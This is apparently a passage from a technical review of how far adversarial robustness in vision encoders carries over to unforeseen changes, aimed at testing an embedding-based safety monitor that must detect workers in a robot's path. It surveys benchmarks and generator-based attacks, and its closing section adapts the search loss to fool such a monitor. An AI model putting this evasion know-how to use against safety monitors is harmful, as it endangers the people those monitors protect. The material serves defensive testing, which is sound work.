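Robustness training guarantees nothing outside the norm ball, but a robust encoder might still handle larger changes better than plain CLIP. The best argument for norm-bounded training is that it changes which features an encoder uses. To withstand the worst pixel change within ε, the encoder has to stop relying on faint patterns that a small change can erase or create, and use outlines and large shapes instead, which ought to survive haze or compression too. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) suggest something close to this in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, and note that robust models rely more on shape and less on texture, as people do.

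Theory does not settle whether pixel robustness carries over to other changes. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, 2022) derives a bound on how much worse a model does on a new kind of attack than on the kind it trained against. The bound depends on how far the model's features can move, on average, under the worst change that an attack allows. Training can keep the features stable only under changes the developer thought of, so the developer has to measure whether they also stay stable under others, such as a moved lamp.

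### Forty-eight models and eight attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) made the first large measurement in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They adversarially trained 48 models on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using eight kinds of attack at various strengths. Then they tested each model on attacks it had not been trained on. The resulting benchmark is called ImageNet-UA, for "unforeseen adversaries".

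Three of the attacks limit how much the pixels change, measured by L∞, L2 or L1 distance (L1 is the sum of all the changes). Elastic warps the image. JPEG alters the coefficients of the compressed file. Fog and Snow add weather, and Gabor covers the image with a striped noise pattern. For each attack, a 200-step gradient search picks the settings that push the model towards a randomly chosen wrong class. For Snow, these settings include the brightness and direction of the snowflakes. The optimised snow did more damage than random snow, even though it was lighter.

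A raw accuracy under attack is hard to interpret, because some attacks are simply harder to withstand. Kang and colleagues therefore compare each model with the best result that adversarial training on the same attack achieves, which they call ATA. For attack A at six strengths ε₁ to ε₆, the score is

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

For Snow, the six ATA values are 84.0, 81.1, 77.7, 65.6, 59.5 and 41.2, which add up to 409.1. A model with accuracies of 80, 70, 55, 30, 15 and 5 would have a total of 255 and a UAR of 62. The overall score, mUAR, is the mean UAR for L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. It leaves out L∞ and L2 because defenders usually train on those norms.

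| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR, L∞ | UAR, L2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 2/255 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 2.4 | 84.7% | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
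| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

The top rows of the table support the argument that pixel robustness carries over to other changes. Training at 4/255 raises the mUAR from 14.0 to 42.3 and lowers clean accuracy by less than three points. The benefit shrinks beyond 8/255. The L∞ score rises from 72.1 at 4/255 to 88.1 at 32/255, while the mUAR falls to 31.8. A developer who picked the radius by L∞ score alone would choose 16/255 and lose almost five points of mUAR.

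Part of that fall is lost accuracy, since the model at 32/255 is also worse on unaltered images. If the mUAR had dropped only in proportion to clean accuracy, it would have ended at 35.7, so some of the loss is overfitting to the norm. This is clearer in the L2 column, where the same calculation gives 62 but the actual figure was 41.9. The model had become worse at handling a slightly different kind of pixel noise.

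L2 training does better overall, but its advantage appears only at larger radii, where it keeps gaining after L∞ training has stopped. At the clean accuracy of the 4/255 model, linear interpolation between the scores of the two nearest L2 models gives the same mUAR of 42.3. The best L2 model reaches only about half the score of models trained on each attack directly, and it improved little on Fog. Training on L∞ and L2 together took twice the computation and raised the best score from 50.7 to 50.9.

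### The enlarged benchmark

In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues revised the 2019 paper, under the same title, with a much larger version of ImageNet-UA that has 19 attacks and uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The main score, UA2, is the plain average of a model's accuracy on eight of the attacks at medium strength. Four of these, Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor, were in the 2019 version. The other four overlay wood grain (Wood), shift the colours of horizontal bands (Glitch), scatter coloured polygons (Kaleidoscope) and turn parts of the image into coarse blocks (Pixel). UA2 values are much lower than mUAR values because UA2 isn't divided by an ATA.

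| Model | Clean | UA2 | JPEG | Snow | Elastic | Kaleidoscope | Gabor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 76.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50, L∞ 8/255 | 54.5% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| ResNet-50, L2 5 | 56.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 15.4% | 11.9% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| ViT-base, L∞ 4/255 | 76.8% | 25.8% | 52.6% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 8.1% | 19.5% |
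| ConvNeXt-V2-large, normal | 87.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 16.1% | 23.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, normal | 86.1% | 27.7% | 14.3% | 14.2% | 42.6% | 46.2% | 29.9% |

Norm-bounded training also helps against these other changes. In the fairest comparison, between ConvNeXt networks of the same size, training at 4/255 raises UA2 from 9.7% to 22.3% and lowers clean accuracy by about eight points. The gain is uneven, though, since the robust ResNet-50 models improve on Snow but hardly at all on Kaleidoscope and Gabor, which cover parts of the picture. A shelf or hanging net that covers part of a worker resembles those two more than it resembles pixel noise.

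DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on 142 million selected images without labels, has the highest score in the table, 27.7%, despite having no adversarial training. That score probably overstates its robustness. Under an ordinary L∞ search at 4/255, DINOv2's accuracy was 15.3%, and a stronger search reduced it to zero. The eight UA2 attacks use the same ordinary search, so a stronger one might lower the 27.7% as well. No one appears to have published ImageNet-UA scores for FARE or TeCoA, so classifiers are the nearest comparison.

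Kaufmann and colleagues also ran their attacks with random settings instead of searched ones, and the order of the models reversed. The normal ResNet-50 scored 55.2%, the L2 model 43.2% and the L∞ model 40.6%. The order reversed because the norm-trained models are less accurate on unaltered images. They actually kept a slightly larger share of that accuracy, at 77% for L2 and 74% for L∞, than the normal model did at 73%. Norm-bounded training therefore seems to help against an attacker who searches for settings, but to lower accuracy when nobody is searching. A company that tested its monitor only on random fog would see the lower accuracy and conclude that the robust encoder was a mistake, while testing only under search would miss the loss of accuracy in ordinary use.

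*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and also found a trade-off, within the same architecture, between robustness to attacks and robustness to natural changes. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 706 robust models on 23 shifts in the data and six unfamiliar attacks. Robustness dropped severely, though the models that were more robust on familiar data generally stayed ahead on unfamiliar data. A robustness score therefore helps to rank encoders, but it gives little information about how well the top-ranked one will do in a new setting. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard public ranking of robust models, warns that a good result there does not guarantee safety in deployment.

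### The 2026 audit of robust CLIP

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, April 2026) audits models that are more like the encoders in an embedding monitor than ImageNet classifiers are. It tested 22 vision-language models, including four plain CLIP models, four FARE encoders, two TeCoA encoders and four versions of SigLIP2, Google's successor to SigLIP. The tests used three kinds of difficult image, none of which involves a norm ball.

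**Typographic attacks** put misleading words in the picture, such as a label reading "dog" on a cat. They work on CLIP because it learned from captioned web images and reads text. The audit used RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects with wrong labels attached, and a second set with the words added digitally. In the warehouse, a sign reading "empty aisle" behind the worker might have the same effect, and a generator can add a sign to any scene.

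ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs selected for difficulty. Its makers kept a photograph only if ResNet-50 models assigned less than 15% confidence to the right answer. People identify about 90% of the photographs correctly.

**Images from searched prompts** came from a generator. A genetic algorithm rewrote prompts for ten kinds of animal over eight generations, keeping those whose images a classifier got wrong. One example prompt is "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day".

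Jia and colleagues conclude that robust CLIP did worse than plain CLIP in most cases and that SigLIP2 did best overall. Robust CLIP classified 34.17% of images correctly on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100. Plain CLIP did poorly too, with 38.25% on the images from searched prompts, where guessing among ten animals would give 10%. These three figures come from different datasets, so they don't show how much robust training lowers accuracy. Heat maps of the models' attention suggest why typographic attacks still work after robust training. Robust CLIP's attention was smoother than plain CLIP's, but it was still drawn to the text.

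This is evidence against the idea that FARE helps with new scenes, but several other differences between the models could explain part of the result.

The first is clean accuracy. Jia and colleagues describe the models as comparable on ImageNet, but ImageNet is the data on which FARE and TeCoA do their fine-tuning. On 13 other datasets, Schlarmann and colleagues measured a loss of 12 points for FARE at 4/255. A lower score on RTA-100 could therefore reflect a weaker model in general rather than a particular weakness for labels. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) describes a correction for this. It fits a line that predicts accuracy on shifted images from accuracy on ordinary ones, and subtracts the prediction:

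effective robustness = acc_shifted − expit( w · logit(acc_ordinary) + b )

Here logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), expit is its inverse, and w and b come from a set of baseline models. If w is 1 and b is −1.5, a plain encoder with 75% accuracy on ordinary warehouse frames should get 40% on altered ones, and a robust encoder with 65% should get 29%. If they actually get 40% and 34%, the robust encoder is six points worse than the plain one but five points better than its ordinary accuracy predicts. This correction helps determine whether robust training harmed the encoder's response to labels or fog. It matters less for the safety of a person in the aisle, because it does not change whether the monitor misses them.

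Differences in model size and training data confound the comparison with SigLIP2. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models on coloured overlays, altered objects, corruptions and changes of artistic style, with no norm limit. None of the models had norm-bounded training. They modelled the share of correct answers that turned wrong as a function of the numbers of training images and parameters. Having ten times as many parameters lowers this share by 12.5 percentage points, and having ten times as many images lowers it by half a point, each with the other held fixed. The formula predicts that the share for a SigLIP2 model with 1,136 million parameters would be about five points lower than for a CLIP model with 428 million, based on size alone. Careful data selection also seems to matter, since DINOv2 had the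 best result with far fewer training images than SigLIP2.

The audit may also omit the best robust encoders. All six of its robust CLIP models are ordinary CLIP models that received brief adversarial fine-tuning. Malik and colleagues fitted adversarially trained encoders to CLIP's embedding space and found that those pretrained on web images and captions kept much more of CLIP's zero-shot ability than those trained only on ImageNet, which kept little. They tested only attacks within norm balls, so it remains unknown how much a misleading sign would affect these stronger encoders.

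### Evidence that robust encoders see more as people do

The main recent evidence that pixel robustness carries over comes from Croce and colleagues, who used human judgements from the NIGHTS dataset. In NIGHTS, people see a reference image and choose which of two others resembles it more. The images differ in pose, perspective, foreground colour, number of items and shape, which are the sorts of things a generator changes. An encoder's output matches a person's choice if the chosen image has the higher cosine similarity to the reference.

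Plain CLIP with a ConvNeXt encoder agreed with people 87.2% of the time. FARE training raised this to 90.6% and TeCoA training to 92.3%. The other CLIP architectures tested also improved, by five to eight points, and robust training did not reduce clean performance. On these tasks, at least, it made distances in the embedding match human judgments better.

Croce and colleagues then built what amounts to an embedding monitor. It gives each image the label of its nearest neighbour among 1,500 stored examples, which are labelled safe, pornographic or uncertain (a class in between). The attacker knew the encoder but not the stored examples and could change each pixel by up to 8/255. With plain CLIP, the monitor correctly classified 91.6% of pornographic images before the attack and 4.2% after it. With FARE, the figures were 92.2% and 75.0%. Under attack, 89.0% of pornographic images passed as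 safe with CLIP, compared with 18.6% with FARE.

This is strong evidence for robust encoders when the attacker edits pixels. Without an attack, however, FARE did slightly worse than plain CLIP, classifying 1.2% of pornographic images as safe compared with 0.2%, although those percentages are based on a handful of images.

I don't think these findings contradict the audit.

NIGHTS tests whether an encoder judges the overall resemblance of two pictures as people do, while the audit tests whether it can name one object despite distractions. An encoder can get better at judging resemblance and still lose details it needs to recognize an object. The warehouse monitor depends more on recognizing objects, because a worker may fill only a small part of the frame. The evidence also lacks a search over changes such as pose and perspective. NIGHTS includes such changes, but nobody searched for ones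 that would fool an encoder, and the search against the pornography monitor stayed within a norm ball.

### What partial carry-over is worth to a monitor

The experiments support using moderate L∞ or L2 training as a partial defence against some distortions found by search, but not as protection against a generator, because the attacks in ImageNet-UA only distort or cover an existing photograph. None of them moves the camera around a shelf or changes the worker's pose.

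An average also hides large differences between families of changes. The robust ViT-base in the table above has a UA2 of 25.8%, but scores 52.6% on JPEG and 8.1% on Kaleidoscope. A contractor who rewords prompts until a scene passes, or a training loop that rewards passing, will end up using whichever change works, so the weakest family is a better guide than the mean. Even that is optimistic, because different scenes may have different weak points. If a monitor caught 90% of scenes under each of eight families, and its failures were independent, it would catch only 43% of scenes under all eight.

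It is hard to predict which changes a model's robustness will carry over to. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 models on images covered with coloured geometric masks. The models were then robust to masks with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not new colours. Similarly, if a company trains its monitor on workers in yellow vests, the monitor could get excellent results on new poses and still miss a worker in grey.

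### A test for carry-over

The company should start with scenes that contain a worker in the robot's path and that the monitor flags. It should then change each scene in one way at a time and count how many the monitor still flags. The families of changes below adapt ImageNet-UA and the audit to the warehouse.

| Family | What to vary | How to measure strength |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise, as a control | Every pixel, in an L∞ ball and separately in an L2 ball | L∞ from 1/255 to 32/255, L2 from 0.6 to 19 |
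| Air and light | Haze, dust, lamp brightness and colour | Contrast between the worker and the floor |
| Image faults | Compression, coarse blocks, shifted colour bands | Compression level, block size, size of the shift |
| Geometry | Camera position and tilt, lens distortion | Pixels or degrees moved |
| Occlusion | Shelves, netting or pallets in front of the worker | Share of the worker hidden |
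| Appearance | Clothing, pose, carried objects | Distance from the examples used to build the monitor |
| Text | Signs, box labels, print on clothing | Size of the text and how directly it contradicts the scene |

Six strengths per family are enough, usually with each about twice the one before. Kang and colleagues set the lowest at the point where a model trained on that change is nearly as accurate as on unaltered images. They set the highest where that model falls below 25% accuracy or where the images confuse people. Few companies will train a model for every family, but reviewers can set the upper limit instead, for instance at the highest strength where nine in ten of them still see the worker. The range has to be wide. One of Kang and colleagues' L2-trained models seemed to withstand Elastic at small strengths but failed at large ones.

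Each family needs a run with random settings and a run with searched settings. The search is much more effective when it uses gradients. In one comparison by Kaufmann and colleagues, accuracy was 74.1% after a random search with 1,000 tries per image and 7.2% after a gradient search. The search also has to target the encoder under test, because reusing one set of difficult images for every encoder would make most encoders look safe. A small ConvNeXt-V2 scored 67.7% on images optimised against a ResNet-50, but only 12.2% on images optimised against itself.

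The company should run all of this on the plain encoder and on robust versions trained at several radii, such as 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Before each run, it should reset the threshold so that every version flags the same share of harmless, unaltered scenes. Otherwise, a version that flags more of everything will appear more robust.

Increasing the training radius can reveal whether a model has overfitted to one norm. Suppose that, from the smallest radius to the largest, the monitor catches 50%, 65% and 75% of scenes under L∞ noise, but 45%, 50% and 42% under L2 noise and 40%, 41% and 33% under occlusion. The last increase improved robustness to L∞ noise but reduced robustness to L2 noise and occlusion, so the company should go back to 4/255. If, at every radius, the monitor catches no more scenes under one type of change than it does with the plain encoder, pixel robustness isn't protecting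 it against that change, however high the L∞ score.

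## Testing with images that a generator has searched for

The attacks in ImageNet-UA distort existing photographs, using kinds of distortion the tester chooses beforehand. A generator removes both limits. It can create an image of an aisle that nobody has photographed, and a search can adjust the image until the monitor accepts it. Researchers have run tests like this on image classifiers since 2018, first with small generators of digits and faces, and now with text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion.

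### Two definitions of an adversarial example

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, defined the two kinds of example that matter here. Let O be the set of images that look realistic to people, o(x) the label people give to image x, and f(x) the classifier's label. T is a set of test images from O. A perturbation-based adversarial example is any member of

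A_p = { x ∈ O : some x′ ∈ T has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }

So x lies within ε of a test image that the classifier gets right, people give both images the same label, and the classifier gets x wrong. An unrestricted adversarial example is any member of

A_u = { x ∈ O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }

The condition for A_p ends with o(x) ≠ f(x), which is the whole condition for A_u, so every perturbation-based example is also an unrestricted one. The reverse is false, because a newly generated image of an aisle with a misread worker in it belongs to A_u even if no test image is near it. Robustness training is meant to empty A_p, and it can do so completely without shrinking the rest of A_u.

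The wider definition also makes testing harder. In A_p, the tester already knows the correct label, because a picture of a worker still shows a worker after a tiny pixel change. Images in A_u have no neighbouring image to take a label from, so Song and colleagues paid people to label the images their generator produced.

### Searching a generator's latent code

Their generator was a generative adversarial network, or GAN. It takes a class y and a list of random numbers z, called the latent code, and produces an image g(z, y) of that class. For handwritten digits, y might be "seven", and changing z changes the handwriting. During training, one network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, the generator learns to make images that this network classifies as real, and an auxiliary classifier c checks that each generated image shows the right class.

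The search leaves the trained generator alone and looks for a z that minimises

L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

| Term | Formula | Role |
|---|---|---|
| L₀ | −log f(y_target given g(z, y_source)) | Makes the tested classifier confident in the wrong label |
| L₁ | (1/m) · Σ max(\|z_i − z_i⁰\| − ε, 0) | Keeps each of the m numbers in z close to a random starting point z⁰ |
| L₂ | −log c(y_source given g(z, y_source)) | Makes the auxiliary classifier confident in the right label |

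With L₀ alone, the search could succeed by drawing an image that really does show the target class. L₂ discourages this, provided that c and f tend to make different mistakes, as Song and colleagues assumed. Without L₁, the search might return the same image every time. The ε in L₁ limits the change to the latent code but not to the pixels.

The weights can determine whether the search accepts a scene. Suppose a search in the warehouse starts from a scene with a worker in the path. The monitor gives this scene a 2% probability of being clear, so L₀ is 3.91. The search then finds a scene in which the worker is half hidden. The monitor's probability rises to 90%, which lowers L₀ to 0.11, but the confidence of a separate person detector drops from 99% to 60%, which raises L₂ from 0.01 to 0.51. With λ₂ = 1, the total falls from 3.92 to 0.62 and the search accepts the new scene. With λ₂ = 10,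 the total rises from 4.01 to 5.21 and the search rejects it.

Song and colleagues explain the method's success in the same way as that of small pixel attacks. The score is roughly linear in the latent code, so many small changes to the code can add up to a large change in the score. For example, if raising any one of 128 latent numbers by 1 raises the score by 0.1, raising them all by 0.2 raises it by 2.56. Adversarial training makes the score less sensitive to each pixel, but a small shift in the latent code can change thousands of pixels by a lot.

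### Two certificates that survived the attack

Song and colleagues tried the search on two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and the other by Kolter and Wong. The certificates guarantee that an attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 can succeed on at most 35.0% of images for the first classifier and 5.8% for the second. For each classifier, the search produced 1,000 misclassified images per digit. Five people labelled every image, and the majority agreed with the intended digit for 86.6% of the images against the first classifier and 88.8% against the second.

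Each certificate covers images within 0.1 of an image in the dataset. The generated digits did not start from a dataset image, so neither result refutes a certificate. Song and colleagues also say that the defence isn't broken.

The 5.8% is a share of dataset images, whereas the 88.8% is a share of images the classifier had already got wrong. The 88.8% therefore shows that most of the failures were real digits, but not how often the classifier fails on generated digits in general. The search also worked less well for some digits than others. When it looked for images of a one that the classifier misread, people saw a one in only about half of the results.

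An ordinary pixel attack can succeed as often as the generated images if the tester allows larger changes. Its success rate was 86.0% at a radius of 0.31 and 83.5% at a radius of 0.2. But people shown an attacked image beside a real one picked out the attacked image 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% and 78.2% for the generated images.

Adversarially trained classifiers did no better than the certified ones. When the search aimed for a chosen wrong label, it succeeded 85.2% of the time on MNIST, 84.2% on photographs of house numbers and 91.1% on faces. Pixel attacks on the same classifiers succeeded 10.4%, 59.9% and 20.5% of the time, although they only had to produce any wrong label and their rates cover all test images.

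### How diffusion models changed the test

GANs worked poorly for more complicated images. In *AdvDiff*, Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) found that a GAN search on ImageNet often produced distorted images or images that actually showed the target class. They used a diffusion model instead.

A diffusion model learns from real images to which its developers have added noise, and its task is to predict that noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise, x_T, and removes a little at each step:

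x_{t−1} = μ(x_t, y) + σ_t · (fresh noise)

Here μ is the model's estimate of a slightly cleaner image, given a class or prompt y. Early steps determine the layout, and later steps add detail. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent code, and a decoder turns the finished code into pixels.

The prompt takes effect through its conditioning, the vectors c that a text encoder computes from the words. At each step the model predicts the noise with the prompt and without it, then exaggerates the difference by a factor w:

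noise estimate = e(x_t, no prompt) + w · [ e(x_t, c) − e(x_t, no prompt) ]

A search can therefore intervene in the sampling steps, the latent code, the conditioning or the prompt.

Dai and colleagues intervene in the sampling steps. After each one, they push the image slightly towards a wrong label y_a:

x*_{t−1} = x_{t−1} + s · σ_t² · ∇ log p_f(y_a given x_{t−1})

The gradient is the direction that most increases the tested classifier's confidence in y_a, and s sets how far each step moves the image in that direction. No single step has to be large, which helps keep the image natural. When the image is finished, the method uses the classifier's gradient on it to adjust the starting noise and runs the process again, for up to five rounds on ImageNet. This requires the classifier's gradients, so in practice the attacker needs a copy of the classifier.

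An attacker can search the latent code without any denoising. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) compresses a photograph with Stable Diffusion's encoder, adjusts the resulting code over 150 steps and decodes it. The attack needs nothing from the tested model because it gets its gradients from a surrogate, a different classifier that the attacker has a copy of. It relies on the two models making the same mistakes.

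Shaar and colleagues penalise pixel changes beyond 16/255, or 0.063, so their method is not fully unrestricted. But the penalty is soft, and their image-quality scores imply a typical change of about 0.077. Compressing and decoding a photograph without any attack changes a typical pixel value by about 0.05, three times the 4/255 radius used to train FARE. A picture that has only passed through such a generator is therefore likely to be outside that radius already.

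*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts the conditioning from the vectors for the image's class name. At each step, the attack tries 60 small random shifts, checks how each affects the tested model's class probabilities, and moves the vectors a short way in a direction that helps the attack. It needs those probabilities but no gradients.

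A search over the prompt can work with even less information. A genetic algorithm like the one in the audit by Jia and colleagues can run on verdicts alone, and the contractor who rewords prompts is doing the same thing by hand. However, a text-driven attack doesn't have to search the text. In *VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025), the user writes a prompt to set the content, and the tested classifier's gradients then steer the sampling steps.

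How much a search lowers accuracy depends heavily on which part of the generation process it changes. When Chen and colleagues searched only the conditioning, ResNet-50 classified 67.9% of images correctly. Accuracy was 20.8% when they adjusted the latent code between sampling steps, and 13.9% when they did both. They did not test prompt search, which is cruder but can make changes that a small shift in the vectors probably cannot, such as adding a stack of pallets in front of the worker.

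### Transfer and query access

Chen and colleagues also ran the most informative recent comparison of what an attacker gains from access to the tested model. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, ran Stable Diffusion's denoising backwards for five steps to get a partly noisy latent code, and then denoised it again, adjusting the code at six points along the way. With only class probabilities to go on, they had to estimate the gradient at each point:

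estimated gradient = Σ_k [ S(x + ηu_k) − S(x) ] / (qη) · u_k

S is the log-probability of the most likely wrong class, each u_k is one of q random directions, and η is a small step size. Each direction that raises S shifts the estimate towards it in proportion to the increase. Each of the six points needs up to 120 queries, so an image needs at most 720.

The query-based search lowered average accuracy across eleven classifiers from 89.4% to 12.1%. The best transfer method, APA-GC, which uses surrogates and makes no queries, lowered it to 17.7%. With half the query budget, the search lowered accuracy only to 21.3%, so it needs enough queries to outperform APA-GC.

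The choice of search algorithm affected accuracy far more than the choice between query and transfer attacks. Chen and colleagues tried six algorithms. With the weakest, SimBA, average accuracy was still 70.8% after 720 queries. SimBA changes one number in the latent code at a time, which is too slow to work well within 720 queries. A company that tested with SimBA would have badly overestimated its model's safety.

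A monitor that compares whole batches of images would also have had little evidence of the attack. FID, a standard measure of the distance between the embeddings of two sets of images, was 57.8 for the unaltered photographs and 59.6 for the attacked ones.

On ResNet-50, the study includes an attacker who sees only the predicted label:

| What the attacker gets from ResNet-50 | Queries per image | Accuracy left |
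|---|---|---|
| Nothing (APA-GC, averaged over surrogates) | 0 | 12.8% |
| The predicted label | 360 | 37.9% |
| The predicted label | 7,200 | 45.2% |
| Class probabilities | 360 | 20.8% |
| Class probabilities | 720 | 10.3% |

The table is not good evidence that a monitor is safer if it reveals only "pass" or "flag". The label-only method moves each image along the classifier's decision boundary towards the original photograph, so its results are barely misclassified, and many return to the correct class when saved with ordinary 8-bit pixels. Extra queries make this worse because they bring the images closer to the original. Another label-only search might do much better, and the top row of the table shows that hiding the probabilities does nothing against transfer.

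Transfer results vary widely. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes only the low-frequency part of the latent code, which holds broad shapes and shading, because different models tend to rely on the same broad features. Its average success rate on models other than the surrogate ranged from 43.0% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate to 65.0% with Swin-B. These rates count every error as a success, and the models already got 10.6% of the unaltered images wrong.

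Shaar and colleagues report much higher averages, from 89.9% to 98.4%. Leaving out the surrogate itself lowers these by little more than a percentage point at most. The gap is probably due more to how much the picture is allowed to change. Eight viewers judged only 19% of Shaar and colleagues' images to be originals, against 91.5% of untouched photographs. This would be a serious drawback for someone tampering with a known photograph, but it matters much less in the warehouse, where there is no original to compare with and an odd-looking scene can still have a worker in it.

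A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of safety. Dai and colleagues' targeted attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on the ResNet-50 whose gradients it used, but the same images worked on a larger ResNet only 20.5% of the time and on a vision transformer 17.8% of the time. A company testing its own monitor has access to the gradients and should use them, even if it expects attackers to have less access.

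### Adversarially trained classifiers under the same search

Chen and colleagues repeated their test on four adversarially trained classifiers, which averaged 83.2% accuracy on unaltered images. The best transfer method cut this to 16.5%, and 720 queries cut it to 9.6%. Accuracy fell to 5.5% with extra guidance that steers the diffusion model towards the classifier's second-ranked class. Some of that last drop may not be due to classifier error, because strong guidance can add features of the second class to the image.

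Three of the four are versions of Inception-v3, an older ImageNet classifier, so they can be compared fairly directly with the ordinary version. Pan and colleagues used the same 1,000-image benchmark, and the table combines their figures with those of Chen and colleagues. DiffAttack is an earlier diffusion method that also relies on transfer.

| Images | Ordinary Inception-v3 | Three adversarially trained versions, average |
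|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| IDATA, with an MLP-Mixer as surrogate | 39.4% | 35.1% |
| DiffAttack | 34.5% | 41.5% |
| APA-GC | 12.4% | 15.5% |
| 720 queries with strong guidance | 2.1% | 4.8% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by seven points against DiffAttack and by about three against APA-GC and the query attack, but lowered it by four against IDATA. The surrogates used for the DiffAttack and APA-GC figures differ slightly between the columns, so I would give little weight to a three-point gap.

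In Dai and colleagues' results, adversarial training weakened pixel attacks much more than it weakened their own method. Against ResNet-50, it reduced the success of AutoAttack, a standard set of pixel attacks, from 95.1% to 56.2% at a radius of 8/255, but reduced their method's success only from 99.8% to 92.4%. Shaar and colleagues' data follow a similar pattern. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DiffAttack was the weakest of eight methods on ordinary models, but on adversarially trained models it came second, behind their own latent search.

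All of these models are classifiers, and none of the studies tested FARE or TeCoA. A robust CLIP encoder might hold up better because it learned from far more varied images, but the changes these attacks make also fall outside the norm ball it was trained to resist.

### From text to rotating objects

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, come closer to what a scene generator does, because they start from a text description with no reference image. They also improve the search by estimating the final image at each step, in at most four large denoising jumps, and computing the gradient on that estimate. This helps because the classifier's output on a half-denoised image is a poor predictor of its output on the finished one.

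The results depend heavily on what counts as an error. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, average accuracy was 15.1% when only the exact ImageNet class counted as correct. It was 35.2% in a second task that accepted any answer within the right broader category, so mistaking a great white shark for a tiger shark was not an error. The second task is the better guide for a monitor, which has to detect a person but does not have to distinguish a welder from a forklift driver.

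To test 3D objects, Hu and colleagues used Trellis, a diffusion model that generates them. During the search, they rendered each object from random camera positions and looked for changes that fooled the classifier on average across those positions. They then tested the classifier on a compressed video of the object rotating. The classifier's accuracy fell from 21.5% on ordinary generated objects to 2.8% on objects found by the search.

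The classifier recognised only 21.5% of the objects before any search. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with flat images, where an ordinary ResNet-50 recognised only 40% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion drew from ImageNet class names, and 72% after they removed ambiguous names. Any test with generated images therefore needs a run without search, or the tester will blame the search for failures that would have happened anyway. Hu and colleagues partly deal with this by reporting that the search fooled the classifier on 92.2% of the objects that the classifier had recognised beforehand.

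The 3D test was also easy for the attacker, since the surrogate and the tested model were the same ResNet-50. When Hu and colleagues moved some of the objects into other software and changed the lighting, materials and camera, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 20.0%. Much of the effect survived, which suggests that changing the renderer may not remove it from a searched scene.

They also ran a small experiment on CLIP, the closest thing in these studies to an embedding monitor. They searched for images that would fool one CLIP model, then asked five other CLIP models to choose between a police car, an ambulance, a taxi and a school bus. Among cases that a model got right without the attack, the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time on the original model and between 27.8% and 62.5% of the time on the other five. The percentages imply only about 40 images per model, so the differences between models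 are rough.

### Aiming the search at an embedding monitor

Apart from that experiment, the attacks aim at a classifier's label. Adapting them to an embedding monitor mainly means replacing L₀. If the monitor is a small classifier on top of an encoder, as in Cosmos, L₀ becomes −log of the probability it gives to "safe", and the rest of the method carries over. If the monitor passes scenes within a distance r of approved embeddings a₁, …, a_n, a suitable term is

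L₀ = max( 0, min over j of ‖φ(g(z)) − a_j‖ − r )

If a scene is 0.9 from its nearest approved neighbour and the threshold is 0.6, L₀ is 0.3. L₀ reaches zero as soon as the scene passes.

I expect the published success rates to overstate the danger to a distance monitor. An image can fool a classifier by crossing a boundary in whatever direction is easiest, but it fools a distance monitor only if its embedding lands near that of an approved scene. Engstrom and colleagues found that matching a robust network's whole embedding tends to make the images look alike. But the search can choose among 5,000 approved scenes, and one of them may show the same aisle without the worker. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

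The attacker also has different access than in the studies. Many monitors use a public encoder, such as SigLIP in the Cosmos filter. An attacker who knows which encoder is used can compute its gradients exactly and has to guess only the small classifier or the approved scenes. This is much easier than attacking one classifier through another, so transfer rates between unrelated models may underestimate the attacker's success.

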